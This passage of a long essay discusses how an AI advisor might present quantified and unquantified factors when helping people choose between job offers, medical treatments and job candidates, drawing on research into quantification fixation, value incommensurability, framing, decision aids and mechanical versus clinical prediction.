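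Chicago Booth similarly advises presenters to stress the size of whatever they can't quantify. The last sentence of the answer does this by describing "more supportive" as a wait that the user can picture. Comparison fluency implies that such a description should weaken quantification fixation, but Chang and colleagues leave confirming that to future research.

The answer is also longer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more without getting better at spotting mistakes. A vivid description can also easily go beyond the evidence. The user saw each team for half an hour, and the insurer's staff may well answer urgent questions between meetings. The advisor should say "you might wait days" only if the user's notes suggest it, and tell the user to ask.

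It also helps to describe the teams without praising either. "A colleague would check your work every day" appeals to someone who wants to learn quickly and puts off someone who hates supervision. Calling the team "supportive" makes that judgment for the user. The advisor should cover the same points for both employers. If it mentions the retailer's mentor, it should say whether the insurer has one, or say that the user doesn't know.

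Part of "culture" is measurable, so the user could ask both employers how many people have left the team in the past two years. That figure would be useful, but it could be mistaken for a measure of the whole factor. Low turnover could mean that staff are happy or that they have nowhere else to go. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about workplaces, where diversity is much easier to quantify than inclusion.

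### Asking first, or holding figures back

An advisor that asks first might write: "Before we look at the pay, think of a job you liked. What was a good week in it like? And is there a salary you couldn't manage on?" The user then has their own standard before seeing a number they might otherwise use as one. Designers of medical decision aids use more formal exercises of this kind, called values clarification. Chang and colleagues don't appear to have tested asking first, so the case for it in choices like this one rests mostly on common sense.

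The main drawback of the question is that it delays a user who wants a quick answer. A less obvious risk is that it creates the preference it is meant to discover. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) argues that the weights people give to different factors are often fuzzy and sometimes don't exist. The paper also cites research by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec for the idea that people carry an arbitrary early preference into later, related choices. A user who says "the team matters most" because it sounds like the right answer may therefore stick to it for the rest of the conversation.

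Asking about a past job is safer than asking the user to rank pay and team, because the user can answer from memory without committing to a priority. The advisor should also return to the question after the user has seen the salaries: "You mentioned the team first. Does $1,000 a month change that?"

An advisor could go further and hold the figures back, describing the teams and adding, "I can compare the pay whenever you want." The closest support for this is a 2011 article by Yang, Hsee and two co-authors, which Chang and colleagues cite. Its subtitle proposes "improving decision quality by removing objective specifications and direct comparisons". That may be good advice for choosing a camera, where a buyer can look at the pictures, but a candidate can't try each job for a year before accepting one.

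The policy is also paternalistic, because it assumes that users will misuse a figure they are entitled to, although the number swayed only a minority of people in the promotion experiment. It fails badly if the figure would have settled the matter, for instance because the retailer's salary wouldn't cover the user's rent and childcare. Users who don't know that a figure exists won't ask for it. Telling users that the figures will come second is much easier to defend, since they can object, but there is little reason to make anyone ask for the figures.

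Of the five, giving the figures and describing the other difference seems best, ideally after asking the user one open question about what they want. This keeps all the information and lets the user check each part.

### The objection to a common scale

Some users will still ask for scores, and the ratings had the advantage of making pay and team comparable. Several scholars object to this. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998) define commensuration as comparing different things according to a common metric, and analyse it as a form of power. In the job example, the power belongs to whoever decides that $12,000 equals two points and a daily review of one's work equals four. If the advisor sets those values, it has made most of the decision before the user sees the answer.

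The philosopher Ruth Chang (not the Chang of the quantification experiments) doubts that such a metric exists. In the New Statesman (2021), she argues that AI wrongly treats values as if they were quantities like length or weight. The joy of holding a newborn child and the pleasure of playing with a puppy, for example, have no common unit.

Factors can still be compared when they share no unit. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that a lifetime achievement clearly contributes more to well-being than an apple pie, although no unit measures both. Likewise, a user can reasonably turn down a job that pays $500 a year more because the manager is a bully, so an advisor would be wrong to say that pay and culture can't be compared.

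Chang's more important claim concerns choices that stay hard. People usually assume that if two options are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, rejects this assumption and proposes a fourth relation, in which options are "on a par". The argument for it works like this with the two jobs:

1. After careful thought, the user finds neither offer better than the other.
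2. The insurer raises its offer by $1,000. The new offer is better than the insurer's old one.
3. The user still doesn't find the insurer's offer better than the retailer's.
4. If the two original offers had been equally good, the raise would have put the insurer ahead. So they were not equally good.

No single score can represent these judgments. Let *u* be the total score of an offer. If neither offer is better, the scores have to be equal, and then

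*u*(insurer + $1,000) > *u*(insurer) = *u*(retailer)

The insurer's improved offer must now score higher than the retailer's, which the user denies. Finer ratings don't help, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal.

One explanation is that one job really is better and the user doesn't know enough to tell. Chang replies with cases in which people have the final say, such as whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to them right now. Someone can find neither tastier, add whipped cream to the pie, and still find neither tastier. This is persuasive for desserts but less so for jobs, because half an hour with a team leaves a great deal unknown. Another explanation, from McKenzie and colleagues, is that people's values are imprecise. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. Whether the cause is parity, ignorance or imprecision, a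 result of 15 to 13 makes the user's judgment look more definite than it is.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, the philosopher proposes that AI models learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who then decide by committing to an option. According to the article, forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values. An advisor following this proposal would say, "On what you've told me, neither offer is clearly better", instead of searching for a tie-breaker.

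Nguyen objects to how scores affect people over time. Value capture occurs when someone adopts a simplified version of a value from outside and lets it dominate their reasoning without adapting it to their own life. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits, and suspects they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art.

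The best-documented case that Nguyen discusses is the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools, which Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, students read about schools' missions, visited them and talked to people. Some schools specialised in academic research, others in corporate law or in serving poor communities, so choosing one made many students think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After the ranking appeared, most students chose mainly by rank. Espeland and Sauder acknowledge that some students were responding to employers, who also care about rank, but a majority seemed to care about the ranking itself.

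A culture score from an advisor could have a similar effect without changing what the user claims to value. Nguyen calls this application capture. The user still says, "I want a team I can learn from", but judges every later offer by whether its team gets a 9. Nguyen experienced the harm this can do while rock climbing. Trying to advance on the standard difficulty scale left Nguyen exhausted and full of dread, and climbing became enjoyable only after Nguyen began looking for elegant climbs instead. A score makes that kind of adjustment less likely because people can use it to judge how well they are doing before they have worked out what they want.

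Unlike a national ranking, an advisor can build a scale around one user's answers, which reduces the problem if it actually does so. An advisor that rates everyone's job offers on the same five headings would be closer to the law school ranking. Nguyen also doesn't think value capture is always wrong, and exempts people who use a metric as a tool, occasionally check whether it serves what they care about, and drop it if it doesn't.

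### Weights the user can check

The strongest reply to all three objections is that the user has to choose anyway, and every choice implies some weighting. If nothing else separates the offers, the user is choosing between the retailer's team and an extra $12,000 a year at the insurer. They make that trade even if they refuse to put a value on the team, but leaving it unstated makes it harder to examine. The advisor could ask, "Would you pay $1,000 a month, before tax, to work with the retailer's team instead of the insurer's?" The user can compare that amount with their other spending, or ask their family.

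This reply is right as far as it goes, but it doesn't justify rating everything. The question uses dollars that appear in the offer letters and leaves the valuation to the user. It concerns two particular teams and needs no general scale of culture. And the user can answer with a range. Suppose the retailer's team is worth between $9,000 and $15,000 a year to them:

| Pay gap in the insurer's favour | What the range implies |
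|---|---|
| $5,000 | Take the retailer's offer |
| $12,000 | Neither offer is clearly better |
| $13,000 (after the raise) | Neither offer is clearly better |
| $20,000 | Take the insurer's offer |

The two middle rows reproduce the pattern in Ruth Chang's argument, in which a small raise does not settle the choice. A range can therefore show the user that a choice is hard, which a total would hide. The range also fits Nguyen's exemption, because it is a temporary tool that the user can revise. Formulas that combine ratings are more useful in hiring, where an employer can compare the results with how people later perform.

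Economists sometimes infer too much about a person's values from their final choice. If the gap is $12,000 and the user's range includes it, McKenzie and colleagues would allow an arbitrary choice. The advisor shouldn't infer from that choice that the team is worth more than $12,000 to this user, or apply that figure to the next decision.

### When a factor deserves emphasis

A measured factor may deserve more weight because the evidence for it is better, so an advisor shouldn't always respond to quantification fixation by arguing against the number. The insurer has put $92,000 in writing, whereas the user's view of the teams comes from a short visit during which everyone was probably on their best behaviour.

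Suppose the retailer's team would be worth $15,000 a year to the user if it is as good as it looked and nothing extra if it isn't. The user thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. On average the team is then worth 0.6 × $15,000 = $9,000, less than the $12,000 pay gap, so the insurer's offer is ahead. If the user talks to two former employees and becomes 90% sure, the value rises to $13,500 and the retailer is ahead. The user values money and good colleagues exactly as much as before, and only the evidence has changed. (The percentages have to come from the user, and the calculation ignores how much they dislike taking a risk.)

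So an advisor can legitimately write, "I'd give the salary difference more weight for now, because you can rely on it and you know little about the teams." It should also say how to find out more. This differs from steering because the advisor gives a reason that the user can question, and the reason doesn't depend on whether a factor is presented as a number or a description. If a review website rated the retailer's culture 4.6 out of 5 from six anonymous reviews, the evidence about culture would still be weak despite the number.

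Emphasizing the unmeasured factor can be legitimate for similar reasons. If the user left their last job because of isolation, the advisor should bring up the insurer's solitary working days and explain why it is doing so. Describing the retailer's team at length merely to offset the $12,000 would be steering if nothing the user has said supports the extra attention. A useful check is whether the advisor would stress the same factor if the other employer had the advantage.

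### What the phrasing tells the user

An advisor also emphasises things unintentionally, because listeners draw conclusions from how a speaker words a fact. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two phrasings "information equivalent" only if a listener can draw no relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice between them. Many logically equivalent phrasings fail this test. In one of their experiments, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one, then placed one of the cups at the edge of the table. Participants asked for "a half-empty cup" chose the originally full cup more often than those asked for "a half-full cup".

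McKenzie and colleagues describe a later experiment that links such conclusions to people's judgments. People valued a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" more than one who "missed 60% of shots". A second group estimated how a typical player performs, and gave lower estimates after reading "made" than after reading "missed". A third group saw the full record, 40% made and 60% missed, together with one of those estimates. They rated the player higher when they saw the lower estimate, so the assumption about typical players was enough to produce the effect. The effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well and presumably knew what was typical.

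The phrase "the insurer pays $12,000 more" may suggest that $80,000 is the normal salary for this work, while "the retailer pays $12,000 less" may suggest that $92,000 is. If the advisor knows the usual pay, it should state it so the user has less to guess. McKenzie and colleagues note that the choice between a number and a word can also convey information, which makes it more plausible that a user would take a figure for pay as a sign that pay matters most.

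In one experiment, just over half of participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether a doctor said a treatment cures 80% of patients or leaves 20% sick. This is reasonable if the wording reflects the doctor's opinion. But an AI advisor may pick a phrase because it is common in similar texts, so the user may be responding to a recommendation the advisor never made.

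This complicates the definition of steering, which requires the information to stay the same. "Only $80,000" steers a user if $80,000 is normal pay, but informs them if the pay is low for the work. Either way, it's better to state the implication openly. For the two jobs, the advisor could add, "I can give figures for pay because they're in your offer letters, but that doesn't make pay more important than the team."

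### A procedure for the advisor

With one measured and one unmeasured factor, an advisor could take these steps in order.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask what a good outcome would look like and whether there is a limit, such as a minimum salary. Treat the answer as provisional. | Judgment. Research on arbitrary preferences supports the caution, but not the benefit of asking. |
| 2. Give every trustworthy figure, and state the difference in a familiar unit, such as dollars a month. | Experiments on risks, in which people understood figures better than words. Extending this to salaries and choosing the unit are judgment. |
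| 3. Describe the unmeasured factor on the same points for both options, and say what the difference would mean on an ordinary day. | Judgment. Comparison fluency predicts that this helps, but no one has confirmed it. |
| 4. Say how good the evidence is for each factor and what the user could still find out. | Judgment. |
| 5. State openly anything the phrasing might imply, including why only one factor has a figure. | Experiments show that people draw conclusions from phrasing. That a plain statement corrects them is judgment. |
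| 6. Instead of rating the unmeasured factor, work out what each choice would imply about its worth, and let the user answer with a range. | Judgment, with simple arithmetic. |
| 7. If the range doesn't settle the choice, say that neither option is clearly better and leave the decision to the user. | Judgment, based on philosophical argument. |

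## Advising on medical treatment

Before asking patients what they value, an advisor has to find out whether their answers could change the choice of treatment. Two treatments may not be as evenly matched as the two job offers, either of which the user could reasonably accept.

### Decisions that depend on the patient

A decision is preference-sensitive when the best option depends on what matters to the person. Treating bacterial meningitis is not such a decision. Antibiotics greatly improve the chance of survival with little burden on the patient, so almost everyone would want them, and discussing values would waste time.

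Many decisions fall in between, and an advisor can use the figures to see where. For the cancer patient, 14 months on treatment A and 11 months on treatment B are equally good if a month on A is worth 79% of a month on B. Patients plausibly fall on both sides of 79%, so the choice is preference-sensitive. If the median on A were 60 months instead of 14, the break-even value would be 11/60, or 18%. A few patients might still prefer B, but an advisor could fairly say that most people would choose A, and would be evading the question by saying only that it's a personal decision.

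Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, is usually the clear choice for younger and fitter patients with kidney failure who can't have a transplant. The choice is much less clear for frail older patients. NephJC's *Motivational Videos and Dialysis Decisions* describes an analysis of more than 20,000 US veterans aged 65 and over whose kidneys had nearly failed. Over three years, starting dialysis added about 9 days of life and reduced time at home by about two weeks. *For some older adults with kidney failure, dialysis may not be the best option* (Erickson, 2024) explains that the comparison was with patients who waited, so the 9 days are the gain from starting at once rather than from dialysis as a whole.

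The researchers counted time away from home, which is part of what a doctor might otherwise call "treatment burden". A patient can therefore compare 9 days with 14 days, and neither factor has the advantage of being the only one expressed as a number. Counting days at home still leaves out a lot, such as how tired the patient feels on those days.

Prepare for Kidney Care, a randomised trial published in The Lancet in November 2026, also suggests that the choice is open for many older patients. It followed 445 people at 31 UK kidney units for an average of 4.5 years, according to the International Society of Nephrology's *ISN-UKKA Webinar* (2026). Some prepared for dialysis and others for care without it. Khusainov (2026), in a Russian-language report for Medical Insider, says the two groups lived for a similar length of time with a similar quality of life, but that only 28% of those who prepared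 for dialysis started it. The trial is therefore better evidence about which plan to make than about dialysis itself. The patient charity Kidney Care UK is suitably cautious in *New research shows dialysis may not be the default treatment*, calling care without dialysis a possible alternative for some people.

*‘Talk CKD Options’* cites research that found clinicians describe the two options inconsistently and with bias. It also cites a review that attributes the tendency to offer dialysis by default partly to limited training. An AI model trained on the same leaflets and articles could easily default to dialysis too.

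### What decision-aid trials can show

Most of the evidence on helping patients with such choices comes from trials of decision aids. In 2024, Stacey and colleagues updated a review of these trials for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of health research. It covers 209 randomised trials with over 107,000 participants. *The Meaning of Screening*, an article about an educational game for prenatal testing, summarises the results:

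- People who used an aid scored 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge.
- They were 1.94 times as likely to judge their risks accurately (95% interval 1.64 to 2.34).
- They were more likely to choose in line with their values if the aid included an exercise for working those values out.
- The review found no evidence that aids increased anxiety or regret.

These are good results for decision aids as packages, although 1.94 is a relative change and doesn't show whether most users judged their risks accurately. The trials also can't show which part of the package helped, because an aid may contain event rates, charts, patients' stories and a worksheet, while the comparison group often gets ordinary care. Knowledge might rise by 12 points because of the natural frequencies, or just because the aid described the options.

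In some areas, few experiments compare individual formats. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* (Coyle, Gillies and colleagues, 2020) found seven studies on how to present risks to people deciding whether to join a clinical trial. All seven used imaginary trials and their results conflicted, although frequencies and some visual aids looked promising. An AI advisor that copies everything in a good decision aid may provide some of the same benefit, but there is little evidence to show which parts it should drop when the user wants a short answer.

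### Exercises for working out what matters

Values clarification means sorting out what matters to a person in a particular health decision. A decision aid can do this implicitly, by describing each option in enough detail that patients can imagine living with it. In an explicit exercise, the patient takes an active part, such as by filling in a worksheet or having a structured conversation.

Some explicit exercises use no numerical weights. Patients may list pros and cons, rank what matters to them, discuss the decision with someone, or read about several people who chose differently and say whom they identify with. In exercises with weights, patients rate the importance of each factor or divide a fixed number of points among the factors. A decision analysis then combines these weights with facts about the options and shows the patient which option fits best.

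In a *time trade-off*, an interviewer asks how much life a person would give up to avoid a bad state of health, and uses the answer to calculate a weight for that state. An advisor could adapt the question for the cancer patient: "How many months of weeks like those on B would be as good to you as 14 months of weeks like those on A?" If the patient says 10, treatment B suits them better, because it offers 11. A patient who says 13 should lean towards A.

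Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed 43 trials that compared explicit values clarification exercises with implicit methods, with no exercise or with each other. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice clashed with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 6) in the 11 trials that reported this outcome. They also slightly reduced decisional conflict, a questionnaire score for how unsure, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a choice. Decision analysis matched choices to values better than the other exercises did.

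One group of experiments in the review compared exercises on the same problem. Adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations.

| Exercise | Choices fitted stated values better | Decisional conflict fell |
|---|---|---|
| Listing pros and cons | No | Yes |
| Rating each factor's importance | No | Yes |
| Dividing points between factors | Yes | Yes |
| Decision analysis | Yes | Yes, where measured |

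The first two exercises made people feel better about their choice without bringing it closer to their values. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise that adapts its questions to the patient's earlier answers, and found the opposite. Patients' choices fit their values better, but they felt no clearer about their values and no less torn. A patient's satisfaction with an advisor is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped them choose well.

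The trials don't establish that an advisor should collect weights and calculate the answer. Witteman and colleagues point out that the trials may be circular. A decision analysis identifies the option that agrees with the values people have just stated, and the trials then count how often people choose that option. The analysis could do well on this test even if the weights were hasty guesses. Nearly half of the trials also involved imaginary decisions, or didn't make clear whether the decisions were real. In the head-to-head trials, people called different factors important depending on which exercise they did, which is a problem if the exercises are supposed to uncover values that people already have.

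The calculation also depends on choices that the patient doesn't see. Suppose patients on A had 4 days a week free of both hospital visits and nausea, and patients on B had 6. This patient divides 100 points, giving 55 to living longer and 45 to good days. One reasonable method scores months as a share of the longer survival and good days as a share of the week:

- A: 55 × 14/14 + 45 × 4/7 = 80.7
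- B: 55 × 11/14 + 45 × 6/7 = 81.8

Another common method gives all of each factor's points to the treatment that does better on it. A then gets 55 points and B gets 45. The first method favours B and the second favours A, even though the patient's answers are the same. Asking the patient directly to choose between 14 months of one kind of week and 11 months of the other avoids this, because the patient weighs actual amounts.

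Open discussion, the method closest to an ordinary chat with an AI, did not do especially well in the review. In one trial with 99 people who had advanced cancers of the digestive system, it improved communication about future care but increased distress, and it had no effect on decisional conflict or well-being. But in another trial, of 894 women with heavy periods, those who discussed what mattered to them were more satisfied and had less invasive treatment, whereas information alone didn't change what women chose. The discussions in these trials probably differed a lot in quality, so they are weak evidence against conversation in general. Still, an advisor shouldn't assume that chatting about values is enough. It can ask one concrete trade-off question and, unlike a fixed worksheet, add a factor that the patient brings up.

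### Best Case/Worst Case

Surgeons often describe an operation by its complication rate. A frail patient who hears "a 30% risk of major complications" still doesn't know what life would be like with or without the operation. Best Case/Worst Case, a method from the University of Wisconsin, replaces the list of risks with stories. Its main elements are narrative scenarios and a chart that the doctor draws by hand to show the choice between treatments (Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues, 2020, *Best Case/Worst Case*). The doctor tells the best, worst and most likely story for each treatment, according to *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*.

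For an operation on a frail 85-year-old, the best case might be: "You spend a week in intensive care and several weeks in a nursing home, and you get home by summer, but you need help with washing and dressing." This story connects events that a list of complication rates would present separately. It also shows that even the best outcome may include something the patient would not accept.

Results from controlled trials are lacking. *A Scoping Review on Goals of Care Discussions in Surgery* credits the method with increasing shared decision-making, and a pilot study with older dialysis patients was also encouraging. The registry record *A Communication Tool to Assist Older Adults Facing Dialysis Choices* lists a randomised trial with 407 participants, which ended in February 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results. The trial tested whether training kidney specialists in the method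 changes communication, patients' quality of life and their use of palliative care. A positive result would not show whether the patients' choices fitted their values better.

More is known about using the method in intensive care. Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues introduced a daily version at eight US trauma centres (*Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units*, 2025). Each day the team notes any major event, marks the best case with a star on a chart and updates the story. The team then tells the family what it hopes for and what it is worried about. On the back of the chart, the family can write what the patient enjoys.

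The researchers estimate that the method reached 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients. It took one or two minutes per patient, but busy teams still skipped it, and average weekly use ranged from 45% of eligible patients at one centre to 100% at another. Clinicians, rather than the families themselves, reported that families understood the injuries better and were less shocked by bad news because they had watched the best case get worse over several days. The daily version follows a single course of treatment, so it can't show whether stories help people choose between two treatments. A randomised trial of the intensive care version, *A Communication Tool to Improve Communication in the ICU*, was still active in May 2026.

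Some clinicians feared that the worst case would frighten families needlessly, or that families would treat the best case as a promise. Others took "best" to mean what they themselves thought should happen, and said the best case was for the family to agree to comfort care. Fritz and colleagues had to explain that "best case" means the most favourable plausible outcome. An advisor could make the same mistake by presenting a quiet death at home as the best case to a patient who wants to live as long as possible.

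A doctor who describes how a treatment might turn out can base the description on an examination of the patient. An AI advisor can draw only on published studies and what the patient has told it, so it should say how often each kind of outcome occurs.

### From a median to a range

Many doctors avoid giving a prognosis. In *Barriers and facilitators of conservative kidney management in older adults with chronic kidney failure*, German kidney specialists said that survival was hard to estimate for patients with several illnesses, and one had never told a patient how many months they had left. But vague answers can mislead families. When researchers asked family members to imagine a relative in intensive care, the family members interpreted a doctor's indirect answers about the prognosis as more optimistic than direct ones.

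An advisor can be direct without pretending to know one patient's future if it gives a range of scenarios. The survival curve from a trial shows how many patients were alive after each month. If the advisor has only the median, *m*, it can make a rough estimate by assuming that the risk of death is the same every month. The share of patients alive after *t* months is then

0.5^(*t*/*m*)

For medians of 14 and 11 months, this gives:

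| Of 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 who die soonest | Within about 2 months | Within about 2 months |
| The middle 50 | Die after 6 to 28 months | Die after 5 to 22 months |
| The 10 who live longest | Live more than 46 months | Live more than 36 months |
| Alive after one year | 55 | 47 |

Survival times differ far more within each group than the two medians differ from each other. If someone picks one patient at random from each group, the chance that the patient on A lives longer is 14/(14 + 11), or 56%.

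The constant risk is only an assumption. Some cancer drugs do little for most patients but a great deal for a few, so two median survival times can be close even when the longest survivors differ by years. The advisor should use the actual survival curve if it can find one. It should also check that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the risk is constant, a trial needs about 540 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between medians of 14 and 11 months.

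### Patients who consult an AI

Experiments on AI health advice have often measured outcomes that matter but don't show whether the advice helped patients choose a treatment that suited them. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people answered medical questions correctly with a model's help, and Warren and colleagues tested whether people believed a model's answers.

In Penn LDI's *Virtual Doctors and Kidney Transplantation* (2026), patients with advanced kidney disease reported stronger intentions to discuss a transplant with their doctor after talking with an AI "virtual nephrologist". That is probably a good result, because the doctor can still explain whether a transplant is possible and what it involves. But patients may not act on those intentions, and Penn LDI leaves the effect on their care open.

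The same kind of result would be harder to interpret for a preference-sensitive choice. If frail patients became keener on dialysis after talking to an AI, they might have understood their options better, or the AI might have steered them. To tell which, researchers would have to ask patients what mattered to them and check whether their choices matched, as the better trials of decision aids do.

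### Two answers for the cancer patient

Suppose the cancer patient asks an advisor to compare treatments A and B, including how long people live on each. The trial was large, its survival curves match the table above, and patients' diaries show 4 good days a week on A and 6 on B. A poor answer might be:

> "Treatment A is more effective, with a median survival of 14.0 months compared with 11.0 for B, a 27% improvement. Nausea is common but manageable. Overall, I'd rate A 8/10 and B 6/10. Quality of life also matters, so I suggest discussing your options with your doctor."

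Nothing in it is clearly false, apart from ratings that can't be true or false. A better answer might be:

> "People lived somewhat longer on A, but had more good days each week on B, so which is better depends on you. Half the patients on A lived longer than 14 months, and half of those on B longer than 11. After a year, 55 in 100 were alive on A and 47 in 100 on B. The middle half lived between 6 and 28 months on A, and between 5 and 22 on B. I can't tell where you would fall, and your doctor may know reasons to expect more or less. On A, you'd go to hospital every week for an infusion and probably feel sick for a couple of days afterwards. Patients had about 4 days a week free of both. B is a tablet you take at home. Patients had about 6 good days a week, and on most days they could cook, walk and see friends. What would you most like to be able to do in the coming months? With that in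 mind, would you rather have 14 months like those on A, or 11 like those on B? You could also ask your doctor whether you can switch if the first treatment doesn't suit you."

| Poor answer | Better answer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "More effective" | "Which is better depends on you" | "Effective" counts only survival, and the choice is preference-sensitive. |
| "A 27% improvement" | 55 and 47 in 100 alive after a year | The percentage sounds large and omits the starting point. |
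| "14.0 months" | "14", with the range for the middle half | The decimal adds nothing, and a median alone looks like a forecast. |
| "Common but manageable" | 4 or 6 good days a week | Readers disagree about "common", and only the patient can say what is manageable. |
| "8/10" and "6/10" | No ratings | Like ChatGPT's heart grades, they predict no event. They also hide the advisor's own weights. |
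| "Quality of life is also important" | Descriptions of an ordinary week on each treatment | The patient can't weigh a factor that the advisor only mentions. |
| "Discuss your options with your doctor" | A specific question about switching | The answer could make the first choice less final. |

The open question comes before the trade-off because a patient who starts by thinking in months may keep doing so. Lemli and Landy's participants gave survival more weight when they had to answer with a number. The better answer is long and contains more figures for survival than for daily life, so an advisor could send only the first paragraph and ask which part the patient wants to hear about next. If a patient asks for a comparison without mentioning survival, the advisor should first ask whether they want to know how long people lived, because some people don't.

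The advisor may need a different figure once the patient replies. If the patient wants to be at a granddaughter's graduation in nine months, the median matters less than the share of patients still alive then, which is about 64 in 100 on A and 57 in 100 on B. The patient would also want to feel well that day, so the advisor could suggest asking whether the hospital can reschedule an infusion.

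## Advising on hiring

After hiring someone, an employer can compare what was predicted about them with how well they did the job. Researchers have used records of these predictions and outcomes to compare two ways of choosing people, and the results are the best argument for using numbers in hiring.

Assessors collect information such as test results, interview ratings and work history. They can then form an overall impression in their heads, or put the ratings into a fixed formula, such as an average. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies that tried both methods on workers or students. It measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the prediction is perfect.

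| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The assessors were experts who knew the jobs, and many had information that the formula lacked. The formula's figures are slightly too high, because weights fitted to one group of people predict less well for another. Correcting for this lowers the formula's correlation with job performance to 0.40, still well above the assessors' 0.28, but the formula then no longer predicts advancement better than the assessors do.

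Kuncel and colleagues describe the gain for job performance as more than 50%, which is a relative change. To see what it means in practice, take two candidates at random. If predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that the candidate with the better prediction turns out to be the better worker is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation. An overall impression picks the better worker in about 59 of 100 such pairs, a formula in 63 to 65, and a coin in 50. A gain of four to six pairs in 100 is valuable to a company that hires hundreds of people and costs almost nothing. But a manager choosing between two finalists should know that the formula still gets more than a third of pairs wrong.

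Formulas also have this advantage outside hiring. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgement in studies of health and behaviour, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

### Why consistent weights help

People don't weigh the same facts in the same way each time. An assessor may be impressed by one candidate's work history and barely look at the next candidate's, without having a reason that improves the prediction. Kuncel and colleagues explain the cost of this with the lens model, a theory of judgment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. If the assessor has no useful insight beyond what the formula captures, and earlier research suggests that such insight usually adds little or nothing, then

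assessor's correlation = formula's correlation × match × consistency

Match is how closely the assessor's usual weights agree with the best ones, and consistency is how closely the assessor sticks to those usual weights. If both are 0.8, the assessor's correlation is 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28, the same as in the table. A formula that applied the assessor's usual weights every time would have a consistency of 1, which would raise the correlation to 0.35. This is why a formula copied from an expert tends to predict better than the expert.

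The weights can be simple. In five of the nine job-performance samples, the formula gave every rating equal weight, and its correlations with job performance averaged 0.33, compared with 0.23 for the experts' impressions. Averaging the judgments of several assessors also reduces noise, and Kuncel and colleagues think this is the most promising improvement for employers who won't give up overall judgments.

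Structured interviews bring the same consistency to collecting the information. Every candidate gets the same questions, and interviewers rate the answers on a scale they fixed beforehand. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, concluded that earlier reviews had adjusted many correlations too far upwards. Their new estimate for structured interviews was 0.42 instead of 0.51, which was still the highest for any common selection method. For unstructured interviews it was 0.19 instead of 0.38. (These figures include statistical corrections that Kuncel and colleagues didn't make, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.)

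### Turning a trait into a rating

Suppose a manager wants to hire someone to lead a customer support team and says that the person must be "good with difficult customers". Two interviewers could both agree with that and still have different behaviour in mind. An advisor can help the manager turn the phrase into a question for every candidate, with a description of what earns each rating:

| Rating | Answer to "Tell me about a customer whose problem you couldn't fix" |
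|---|---|
| 1 | Blamed the customer, or ended the call without explaining anything |
| 3 | Explained the problem politely but offered nothing else |
| 5 | Found out what the customer needed, offered an alternative and later checked that it had worked |

Answers that fall between two descriptions get a 2 or a 4. Interviewers write down what the candidate said and rate it independently before comparing notes. The rating is still a judgment, but another person can read the answer and the description and disagree with the rating.

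The manager does the same for two other traits, product knowledge and training new staff, and interviews two candidates, Dana and Lee.

| Trait | Dana | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult customers | 5 | 3 |
| Product knowledge | 2 | 5 |
| Training new staff | 4 | 3 |

Who comes first depends on the weights:

| Weights, in the same order | Dana | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 3.50 |
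| 25%, 50%, 25% | 3.25 | 4.00 |

The ratings themselves are also uncertain. If a second interviewer gives Dana a 4 for difficult customers, Dana's lead in the middle row disappears.

The finding that equal weights work well applies to large groups of candidates, where most people are better than some rivals on nearly everything and rank in much the same place under any sensible weights. Finalists are often close overall but strong in different ways, so the weights can decide between them. The manager should therefore set the weights before the interviews, because afterwards it is too easy to choose weights that favour whichever candidate the manager already likes.

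### A résumé score is a different kind of number

None of this evidence supports asking a chatbot to "score these two CVs out of 100". The formulas in the studies combined tests, interviews and work exercises, and the researchers compared the results with people's later performance. A chatbot that reads a CV has only the candidate's own summary of their career. It can't observe how Dana treats an angry customer, and nobody has checked whether people it scores at 82 do better than people it scores at 74.

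A language model may not apply the same weights to each candidate. If it doesn't, its score is closer to an overall impression than to the output of a formula, and is just as noisy. There is little evidence on how often models contradict themselves about the same résumé. HackerNoon's *AI hiring a coin flip for your career* describes one writer's informal test of several models, one of which could give the same candidate 53 and then 97. The result resembles the heart grades that ranged from F to B.

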